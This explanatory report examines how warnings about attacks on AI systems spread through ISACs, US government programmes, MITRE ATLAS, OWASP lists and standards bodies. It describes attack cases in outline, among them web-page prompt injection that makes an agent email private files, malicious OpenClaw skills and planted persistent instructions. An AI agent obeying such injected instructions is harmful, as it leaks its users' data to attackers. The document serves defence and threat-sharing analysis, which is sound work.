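Health-ISAC publishes a quarterly "Heartbeat" on the health sector. A quarterly summary is useful for spotting trends but slow as a warning. An incident from 1 April would be about three months old by the end of the second quarter.

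A company considering joining an ISAC could ask how many alerts in the past year described a new attack on an AI system, and how many of those came before any public report. The answers would be better evidence of the value of membership than the public papers are.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

Each existing ISAC serves one sector, but the same attack on a language model can affect a bank, a hospital and a water company. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, proposed an ISAC for AI threats. The plan warned that using AI in critical infrastructure "exposes those AI systems to adversarial threats", Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to CyberScoop, the plan also named data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that safety-critical systems should be able to detect.

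The Department of Homeland Security was to create the AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted after a conference in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters at the same event that the proposal was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date.

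By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan came out, there was no public sign that the government's centre had opened. A private body launched under the same name in October 2025, so an alert or invitation from "the AI-ISAC" may not come from the government. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that Andersen said he wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's own efforts.

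IT-ISAC opposes a new centre for AI. It argues that AI is one tool among many for attackers, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or customised malware. Officials can already share what they know through trusted channels between the government and the existing centres. The sector centres also understand their members' needs and can adapt advice to meet them.

The comparison with phishing is persuasive for attacks that use AI, because a bank's defenders need to stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. The comparison is less persuasive for attacks on AI systems, because the few companies that train and run the models hold much of the evidence. If someone finds a way to make a popular model leak its users' data, the developer may see it in its logs long before any hospital notices. A centre that included the developers could pass the warning to every sector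 at once. *AI in the Cyber Trenches*, published by the think tank AEI, supports the proposal and expects the centre to exchange threat intelligence, vulnerability alerts and advice on countermeasures.

IT-ISAC's remaining arguments still apply, because a developer could send the same warning through the existing centres. There is no public evidence on whether developers would do so. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the answer, since a new centre could compete with it for members and government attention.

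Another proposal would make AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the 16 that the US government recognises. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argued for this in August 2026 on behalf of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposing CISA as the lead agency. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the status can bring free government services, including real-time threat intelligence. The designation would not by itself produce a working exchange of warnings. Bob Kolasky, a former DHS official, cautioned that the existing sectors vary widely in how they function.

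### The JCDC playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) sets out a US government procedure for reports of attacks on AI systems. It comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies and with other agencies in the United States and abroad. CISA published it after two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through their response to an incident.

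The playbook includes a checklist for anyone reporting an incident or a flaw. According to Executive Gov's summary, the report should describe the problem, how someone detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. Other operators need the same facts to judge whether a warning is relevant to them. The playbook sets out what CISA will do with the report and uses the Traffic Light Protocol to control who else sees it. The playbook does not cover fairness or ethics, so it suits attacks on AI better than the incident databases that mix attacks with accidents.

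CISA asks partners to share information "early and often" because the causes of problems in AI systems are hard to find. Early sharing makes warnings faster but less certain, since a report may describe a strange output that later proves to be an ordinary error. Taking part is voluntary, and the existence of a procedure doesn't show that companies use it.

CISA's ability to act on reports is also in doubt. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts have made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). That is one person's account, but it points to a practical weakness of private channels, which depend on people who know and trust each other. In November 2026, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new task force. Experts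 told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

### ANCHOR-CI

From 2006, companies and officials could also discuss threats in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. DHS disbanded it in 2025, to the dismay of many companies, and replaced it in July 2026 with a framework called ANCHOR-CI (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure).

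ANCHOR-CI has four types of council and an initial term of two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Its councils advise DHS, assess emerging threats and exchange good practice. Matt Hayden, another former DHS official, told CyberScoop that CISA can also call meetings about a new threat at short notice and add individual companies to an existing sector. An AI developer could therefore join a discussion without waiting for Congress or the White House to create an AI sector. The framework could help officials and companies understand a new attack, but ordinary operators can't subscribe to it for alerts.

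The old council offered its participants protection from liability, which let executives discuss incidents as a group without worrying about antitrust law or regulators. ANCHOR-CI's founding document omits that protection. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the centre's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, says that the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Companies would want more protection in any case, but these risks can also delay early warnings, because a lawyer who fears a lawsuit is likely to advise a client to wait until it knows exactly what happened.

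The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including some linked to AI. Nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. According to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, a majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation. The board could improve the evidence about an attack, but only after serious harm.

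### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main legal protection for sharing in the United States comes from this Act, often shortened to "CISA 2015" although it has no special connection with the agency of that name. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of how an attacker exploited a flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks the attack. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), by a law firm, lists the main protections:

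- Companies that exchange such information with each other are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so.
- They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes.
- Members of the public can't obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- Sharing information does not waive legal privilege or the protection of trade secrets.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

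The protection for monitoring matters because some of it might otherwise break laws on wiretapping or surveillance, as CNA points out.

Congress wrote the Act before today's language models existed. Text hidden in a letter to make an AI assistant leak patient data would probably count as a threat indicator, because it describes a way to exploit a security flaw. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot produce offensive text is less certain to count. A company that wants to share one may first have to ask its lawyers, which takes time.

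The Act had an expiry date of 30 September 2025, and Congress has since kept it alive through short extensions.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force, after two further extensions |

The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that shared information during the lapses therefore regained their protection, but they couldn't have counted on that at the time.

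As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not extended the Act beyond 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House had passed a defence bill that would renew the Act until 2035 and add a definition of AI, and that 35 business associations had urged Congress to keep that provision. The Senate had not yet voted. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process on 3 December for a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Another short extension was plausible, since all three earlier ones came in funding bills. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, had blocked a long-term renewal over free speech concerns.

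It is hard to say how much a lapse would slow warnings. Industry groups describe the law as essential, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the 2025 lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. FS-ISAC had also operated for 16 years before the law existed. But the lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law. A longer gap could have a larger effect, particularly on a company that was about to share for the first time.

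### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, which it calls an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It is meant to handle flaws that AI models find in software of all kinds, not just AI systems. New models can find such flaws faster than people can check and repair them. A senior official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said the aim was to avoid wasting effort on scanning for or fixing the same flaws twice.

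In August, CISA and the Treasury launched the software behind Gold Eagle. It takes in reports of flaws found by AI, checks them and removes duplicates, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet the requirements become cases in VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where researchers, vendors and coordinators handle disclosure. Because Gold Eagle feeds into coordinated disclosure, the public still has to wait for an advisory at the end of that process.

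Gold Eagle's stated purpose overlaps only partly with attacks on machine learning systems. A flaw that an AI model finds in a bank's accounting software belongs in Gold Eagle but has nothing to do with attacks on AI. A missing password check that a model finds in Langflow is relevant to both, because Langflow is supporting software for AI agents. A poisoned training set is an attack on AI but falls outside Gold Eagle's purpose. Prompt injection is harder to classify. EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw, had a CVE record like an ordinary software flaw, so a similar flaw discovered by an AI model might qualify.

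The White House didn't name the companies that take part, and early news reports described them differently. Gold's article mentions open-source software partners, while Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that developers of open-source AI models are included. There are no public figures on how long Gold Eagle takes to check a report. Removing duplicate reports well could shorten the queues that delay vendors' repairs and lead to earlier public advisories, but slow checks would add another delay before anyone hears of the flaw.

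Gold Eagle may also depend on the 2015 Act. In a July letter, part of a campaign to renew the Act, industry associations told House leaders that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" if the law lapsed. They said the administration believes the programme relies on the Act (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

### Sharing among AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

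If one member catches a group of accounts trying to copy its model, it can describe the pattern of queries to rival members, who may find the same group in their own logs. Members can also warn each other about jailbreaks that work on several models. The recipients can repair their systems at once, which protects customers who never learn of the problem.

But those customers can't use the warning to protect anything else. A company that runs an open model on its own computers gets no benefit from a repair to someone else's service. Developers outside the Forum may miss the warning too. Nobody has published how many reports the members exchange or how quickly. Longpre and colleagues saw little sign of sharing between competitors, but outsiders would find few traces of a confidential exchange.

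The European Union has a comparable legal arrangement for companies in general, but none specific to AI. Article 29 of its NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange cybersecurity information, including information about vulnerabilities, attack techniques and near misses. The two groups the directive regulates, essential and important organisations, must notify the authorities when they join such an arrangement. A European hospital could use one to warn others about the referral letter, with much the same limits on who receives the warning as in an American ISAC.

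## Public catalogues of attack techniques

People who report the same attack often use different terms for it. Microsoft called EchoLeak "AI command injection" when nearly everyone else called it prompt injection. A public catalogue gives each technique a fixed name, describes it, and links it to examples and mitigations (measures that make the technique harder to use). The two best-known catalogues in this field are MITRE's ATLAS and the top-ten lists of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

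New attacks rarely appear first in a catalogue, because its entries draw on earlier reports from other sources. A catalogue is most useful to a reader who has heard of an attack and wants to know whether it is new, what it resembles and what to do about it.

### What ATLAS contains

MITRE modelled the structure of ATLAS on that of ATT&CK. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. A case study describes one attack or demonstration and matches each step to a technique.

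Suppose a web page contains instructions that make an AI agent email a private file to a stranger. This attack would combine two ATLAS techniques. Getting the agent to obey the page is indirect prompt injection, and getting it to send the file is "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation". A defender can look up each technique and try to block either one. MITRE (2026) recommends countering the exfiltration by having a person approve the agent's actions or by restricting the tools it can use on untrusted data.

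MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if real attackers have used it, so the AI-focused techniques it added in October 2026 should all come from real operations. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also includes techniques that have worked only in research, at its lowest evidence level, "feasible". ATLAS can therefore warn of an attack earlier, but a reader who ignores the evidence levels could mistake a laboratory result for a real attack.

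### Who contributes and who checks

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study for ATLAS. Much of the recent work has come through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs with companies. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 of these companies, including five banks, a hospital operator and several security firms.

The website automatically checks each uploaded case study against a schema, which specifies the information a file must contain and its format. The project's README file, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, describes this check but not how MITRE's staff decide whether the attack happened as claimed. A file can pass this check and still contain a false account, so readers should follow an entry's references to the original report.

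Some users of the ATLAS catalogue publish more about their own checks. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, accepts reports for a public list of threats to its software. Its maintainers look at new reports within 48 hours, verify that the attack is feasible, and then assign the matching ATLAS entry. Readers can then use the entry to compare the threat with similar ones in other products.

Each technique in ATLAS carries a single evidence level, which reflects the strongest evidence so far.

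### From irregular to monthly releases

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 13 case studies. The catalogue has grown a great deal since then, particularly in late 2025. The November figures below come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security firm Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log. The other figures come from MITRE's own release notes and data.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
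|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | – | – |

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 18 in the two months after September 2025. MITRE was catching up with AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf. A catalogue also grows when its editors divide one broad technique into several, so the faster growth doesn't show that attackers became more inventive that autumn.

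For an early warning, the time between releases matters more than their size. MITRE lists 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025. Some came a month apart, but after March 2024 there was nothing until October. An attack that became public on a random day in those 52 months had a greater chance of falling in a long gap than in a short one, so the average wait for the next release was more than half the average gap:

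average wait = sum of squared gaps ÷ (2 × total time) = 216 ÷ (2 × 52) ≈ 2.1 months

Cunningham and Dotter announced in May 2026 that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases, which reduces the average wait to about half a month. The version numbers in Vectra AI's account suggest that updates had already become more frequent over the winter.

Both figures are minimums, because someone also has to notice the attack and write the entry. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a case called ShadowRay that took much longer. Ray is a program that spreads AI workloads over many computers. In late 2023, its developers dealt with several newly discovered flaws, but one part of the program still let outsiders start jobs without permission. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans didn't look for it. Attackers used it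 for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency.

ATLAS added the case in autumn 2024, at least nine months after the developers had dealt with the other flaws. The entry came too late to warn the first victims, but it clearly described a danger that scanners had missed because of an argument over terminology. Colter and colleagues repeat an estimate that the hijacked computers cost users almost $1 billion, without explaining where it comes from.

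### The OpenClaw report

MITRE's first "rapid response" report is about OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. Users can extend it with "skills", which they download from a public registry. In early 2026, researchers reported a series of serious weaknesses in it. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced MITRE's report, which covers four cases, on 9 February.

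| Date MITRE gives | What researchers showed | Days until the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet, and an outsider could read stored passwords and take over the agent | 15 |
| 26 January | A skill with a malicious prompt inside it could run code on the user's computer | 14 |
| 1 February | One click on a link could give an attacker control of the computer | 8 |
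| 3 February | Text on a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, so that the attacker could keep sending it commands | 6 |

The average delay is about 11 days, far shorter than the old wait for a release, though the exact figures depend on the starting dates. The IT security firm Conscia says OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 repaired the one-click flaw. If that number is a date, the fix came out 11 days before MITRE's report, not eight. An 11-day delay would still be too slow for a flaw like the one in Langflow, which attackers tried to exploit within a day of the advisory.

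Because MITRE published the report quickly, its advice was incomplete. For three of the techniques, including the one in which an attacker changes the agent's own settings, MITRE listed the mitigations as "still under investigation". Readers learned of the danger but not what to do about it, beyond obvious steps such as taking the control panel off the internet.

Researchers carried out all four attacks. They exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the malicious skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour. That count is a poor estimate of how many people a criminal could have reached.

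Conscia reports that real attackers also used the registry, in a campaign that placed 341 malicious skills there, 12% of all those available, mostly to install a program that steals data from Macs. Later scans found more than 800 malicious skills. MITRE rated this kind of software supply chain attack as "realized", along with exfiltration through an agent's tools. It rated the other techniques in the report, including prompt injection, as "demonstrated".

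### Confidential incident sharing

ATLAS also shares some incident data privately. In September 2024, MITRE opened a website where anyone can report an incident involving an AI system. MITRE says a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised data about other organisations' incidents in return for their own reports. The website collects details of the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the problem was detected. It stores them in STIX, a standard format that recipients can load into their existing security tools.

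Colter and colleagues compare the scheme with CVE, which MITRE runs, and with an aviation system for sharing safety data. The scheme is more like the aviation system, since CVE records, unlike the scheme's, are public. Like an ISAC, the scheme could reveal cases that a victim would never announce, but it could also connect cases from different sectors.

There are no public figures on how many reports the scheme receives, how many organisations belong to it or how quickly they get the data. MITRE was still inviting reports in February 2026, 17 months after the launch, which shows that the website was still open but not that people were using it. The four OpenClaw cases don't show whether people were using it either, because they came from researchers, not victims.

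### The OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. In August 2023 it published the first *Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*. Volunteers wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds to reduce them to ten. The 2025 edition followed in November 2024. In December 2025, OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published a separate list for AI agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, dated 2026.

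Prompt injection came first in both editions of the language model list. The agent list starts with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes the agent's objective, often through prompt injection.

A high place on such a list means that the volunteers considered the risk serious, not that they counted more attacks of that kind. For the 2021 edition of its older list, OWASP drew eight of the ten categories from test results that companies had contributed and two from a survey of practitioners. Comparable data on language models were scarce in 2023, so expert votes were a reasonable substitute, but voters who have all read the same few reports may overrate the risks those reports describe.

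The fixed length also affects the content. Model theft had its own entry in the 2023 list, but the 2025 edition put it under "unbounded consumption", a category about excessive use of a model that also includes running up the owner's bills. The editors had only rearranged the categories, but someone who read the list as a record of attacks might conclude that model theft had become rarer.

The lists are too slow to give early warning, since about 15 months passed between the first two editions. They are more useful for checking whether an organisation has overlooked a whole class of risk. Vendors also use them to describe their products. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) presents a security tool that covers all ten of OWASP's agent categories, but a tool could address every category and still stop few of the attacks in each.

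### How real are the "real-world" cases?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) make the best-known criticism of ATLAS in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They examined eight cases, drawn mainly from ATLAS, with some from well-known papers that claimed to show practical attacks. They counted a case as real only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that didn't want it, and with malicious intent.

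| Case | What Raff and colleagues objected to |
|---|---|
| Getting malware past Cylance's detector | Researchers disclosed the flaw, and there was no confirmed criminal use |
| Copying a translation model | Academic work without malice, and of little use to an attacker |
| Facial recognition code and data left open online | Outsiders disclosed the problem, and there was no confirmed criminal use |
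| A sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic work; the sticker attracts attention, and there are easier ways to hide |
| Getting spam past Proofpoint's filter | Researchers disclosed the flaw, and other defences still worked |
| Fooling face recognition at a Chinese tax office | Ordinary security measures could largely have prevented it |
| Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None, but neither side needed machine learning |
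| Fooling a voice recognition system | Academic work in an unusually favourable setting |

Six of the eight cases were academic work or disclosures without a confirmed attack. Only the tax office case was clearly a malicious attack on a machine learning system. The thieves used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass the office's identity check, and obtained $77 million.

Raff and colleagues objected that the translation case posed little practical risk. The researchers in that case had copied the model for one pair of languages, but commercial services support more than 100 languages. A thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to cover every pair, and might as well build a new system.

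Eight cases are too few to show what share of ATLAS entries describe real attacks, especially since some of the eight came from elsewhere. Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that people had carried out by hand, such as the poisoning of Tay, which had real consequences. This made real attacks look rarer than they were. The paper is from 2023, so it predates the catalogue's entries on AI agents.

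The evidence levels, which MITRE introduced two years later, address part of the criticism. On its own, the hat would be only "feasible", one level below the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint. But MITRE assigns levels to whole techniques, so the tax office fraud is enough to make the evasion of face recognition "realized", and a reader who finds the hat under the same technique might think that criminals wear such hats. MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, and that label is more useful than the technique's level for judging a single case.

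Neither label measures practical risk, which depends on how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an ordinary model and a "robust" one, trained to resist adversarial examples but less accurate on normal inputs. If all errors cost the same and the extra training is free, the robust model is worth having only if

loss of accuracy < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

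For a model with 95% accuracy, the acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points if 1% of inputs are attacks, but only 0.0095 points if one input in 10,000 is. The model's owner can accept a larger loss if a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary error, as it might in loan fraud. A "realized" rating shows only that attacks have occurred somewhere, not what share of inputs they make up.

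MITRE itself blurs this distinction. Its OpenClaw report uses maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood" and highlights the techniques that occur most often in its four cases. Researchers carried out all four, so these frequencies reflect what researchers tried. Sundar nevertheless describes the techniques as ones adversaries rely on.

Others who reuse the catalogue also tend to drop its evidence levels. ThreatQ, a product that collects threat information, imports ATLAS entries as techniques "used by threat actors", although some have only worked in research. Adversa AI calls the four OpenClaw demonstrations "confirmed attack cases". Anyone who finds an ATLAS entry in another product should check its evidence level in ATLAS before acting on it.

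### Contributors with something to sell

Security firms supply many of the entries. Zenity says its researchers helped develop 14 of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, adapting them from a list the firm had already published. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and the page announcing the new entries invites readers to book a product demonstration. HiddenLayer, the security firm behind one of the four OpenClaw cases, was a partner in the Secure AI project in 2024.

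A firm in this position has an incentive to make its speciality look urgent and to describe attacks in the terms its product uses. Customers may then compare products by how many ATLAS techniques they cover, which favours the firm that helped write the list.

The contributions have nevertheless been useful. Seven of Zenity's 14 entries are full techniques, and five of those appear in the OpenClaw report less than five months later. MITRE could describe the new attacks quickly partly because the techniques already had names. Firms that test agents for a living are also likely to see such attacks early. Banks and other customers take part in the same project, and they have no reason to exaggerate.

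Bias is more likely to affect what the catalogue emphasises than to produce false entries. No firm has a commercial reason to propose an attack that no product can stop or that affects only a few small operators, so such an attack may take longer to be added. Readers can allow for this bias by checking whether anyone besides the firm that proposed a technique has reported a case of it.

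## Standards working groups

Standards set out what organisations should do about the kinds of attack that catalogues describe. A group of experts writes the text, outsiders comment on the drafts, and at most standards organisations the members then vote. This process usually takes years. Buyers can write a standard into a contract, and auditors and regulators can check a product against it, so suppliers find it hard to ignore an attack that a standard covers.

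### How ISO and IEC write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. Their members are national bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany. In their joint rules, ISO/IEC (2026) divide the work into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee studies a subject that isn't ready for a standard | Up to 24 months |
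| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 in a hurry |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a first draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies consult at home, comment and vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

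At the default lengths, the votes and comment rounds take at least 38 weeks. A committee can shorten the first vote, skip the committee stage if its experts already agree, and skip the last vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes. That still leaves 20 weeks of voting, plus the time to write the text.

The central office cancels a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, plus one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO (2026) says this limit replaced a set of different timetables on 5 October 2026. A subject can first spend 24 months at the preliminary stage, so more than six years can pass before the final vote.

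If an attack becomes public during the enquiry, a national body can ask in its comments for the draft to cover it, and the working group can revise the text. During the final vote, the rules forbid technical changes and hold any comments for the next revision. The central office has up to 12 weeks to send out the final draft, so the content can be 24 weeks old at publication even if everyone meets the deadlines.

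After publication, the committee decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. From May 2027, it will do so according to a "stability date" on the covers of late drafts, which will show readers how long the committee expects to leave the text unchanged.

### ETSI's two kinds of document

ETSI, a European standards organisation for information and communications technology, publishes its standards free of charge. It published its requirements for securing AI models and systems first as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then as a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the prefixes indicating who approved each text.

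ETSI's *Standards making process* explains that a technical committee can approve a technical specification by itself. ETSI's secretariat then tidies up the text and publishes it. A European Standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote by national organisations, with at least 71% of the weighted votes in favour.

The enquiry and first vote last 90 days. According to ETSI's list of milestones, a second vote of 60 days follows if comments lead to changes, and any technical comments made during that vote are held for a future release. The European Standard therefore takes at least three months longer than the specification, or at least five months longer if there is a second vote.

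More people have checked the later document, but it is not a new warning, and the two documents are not independent evidence of a danger. Both arrange their requirements by the stages of a system's life, from design to end of life, instead of by attack. This makes them more useful to a team planning its security work than to someone looking up a particular attack.

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, went through a simpler process, in which countries don't vote. The 2025 edition has six authors, from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British and American government AI institutes. NIST's Editorial Review Board approved it on 20 March 2025, and NIST published it four days later.

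NIST released a draft for comment in March 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on adversarial machine learning threats* dates the two finished editions to 4 January 2024 and 24 March 2025. The first took about ten months from draft to publication, and the second followed 445 days later. If an attack became public on a random day between the editions, the next edition was about seven months away on average. The delay before an attack could be covered was longer in practice because the authors had to stop adding material before publication. The first edition's publication number ends in "e2023", so dating the edition by its number understates how long NIST took.

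The 2024 edition drew on research of widely varying age. Academics had published the first model extraction attack in 2016, more than seven years earlier, and had studied adversarial examples for even longer. Research on attacks against ChatGPT was at most 13 months old. The edition lists "large language model" and "chatbot" among its keywords, so NIST had taken up the subject fairly quickly.

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues added a section on the security of AI agents. Some of the relevant research came from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), where one of the authors worked. The institute had described its first experiments on hijacking agents in a blog post that January, two months before the new edition came out.

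The keyword lists are a poor guide to what changed. The 2025 list adds "abuse" and drops "trojan attack" and "backdoor attack", but the 2025 edition still covers backdoors. Readers who want to know whether an attack is new to the taxonomy have to compare the full texts.

NIST also publishes its corrections. It replaced the file on 1 April 2025 to update the authors' affiliations and improve the descriptions of figures. In June it noted an error that it would fix in a future version.

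Two of the authors worked for Cisco, which sells AI security products and promoted the new edition on its blog. Any bias is more likely to affect the emphasis than the definitions, as with the firms that contribute to ATLAS. NIST intends the taxonomy to give other standards a common language, so a careless definition could spread to many later documents.

News reports can confuse attacks on AI with attacks that use it. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) has an accurate headline, but its first sentence describes a guide to fighting "artificial intelligence-powered cyberattacks".

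### Two standards with dates

ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard on security threats to AI systems. To support the EU's AI Act, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are jointly writing prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, according to the commentary site ISO27001security. The date of the public draft comes from BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025), and the publication date comes from ISO/IEC (2026). For the European standard, the starting date comes from DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), and the other dates come from CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026).

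| Step | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 2022 | 2 October 2024 |
| Draft open for comment | 16 April 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Final draft | 12 March 2026 | Possibly none |
| Publication | 14 October 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |

ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to develop. It spent seven months at the final draft stage, longer than the 24 weeks the new rules allow, although most of that time fell under the old rules. Under the old procedure, as ISO describes it, national bodies only vote yes or no at this stage, so the standard is unlikely to cover any attack that became public after early March 2026.

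The ISO27001security blog post *AI security standard 27090* attributes such delays to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on a worthwhile text. It also notes that the project began in the year ChatGPT was released, so the subject changed enormously while the group was writing.

The published standard sets no requirements. It aims to help organisations of any size understand threats to AI systems, and explains how to detect and mitigate them. Based on the draft, ISO27001security expected the standard to spend about a page on each threat, including model theft, describing the threat, its possible consequences and how to deal with it. It also expected a long list of references, including academic research. A security team that knows little about AI could use the standard as an introduction, then follow the references for details such as success rates.

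The European standard has more legal force. It supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires protection against attacks on high-risk AI systems. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission had not done so when the draft came out. According to the draft, its text may change and nobody should call it a European Standard yet.

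The draft covers five classes of problem:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

For each class, there are measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Another chapter covers testing and includes a clause on how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has. Without such a clause, a company could test its product only against attackers who know nothing about it and report misleadingly good results.

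The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It therefore does not cover flaws like the missing password check in Langflow, and a product could meet every requirement in the draft and still run on a server that anyone can take over.

The project is late. Its catalogue entry gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, which began 253 days later. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the final vote whenever the enquiry has a positive result, which they call an exceptional and temporary measure.

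The drawback of the shortcut is that comments from the enquiry can only affect the next version. According to DIN (2026), the public in Germany could comment on prEN 18282 until 15 July 2026. If the shortcut applies to this standard, a comment that pointed out a missing attack may help improve the second version but not the first. The faster process would let companies use the standard sooner, but would not make its content any newer.

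### Drafts and consultations as early signals

Readers can learn about a standard before its final text is published. BSI's public draft of ISO/IEC 27090 appeared 18 months before the standard, and the European draft came out eight months before its forecast publication date. ETSI lists the standards it has started in its online work programme.

Working group documents mostly give notice of what auditors and customers will soon ask for. By the time a group writes several paragraphs about an attack, other people have usually published it. A company that reads the European draft in 2026 will probably have heard of data poisoning already, but it can still prepare its records and tests before the standard applies.

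Discussions inside a working group could give earlier warning of attacks, since some of the experts may know of unpublished cases. However, outsiders rarely see these discussions. ETSI, for example, makes its records of technical discussions available only to members.

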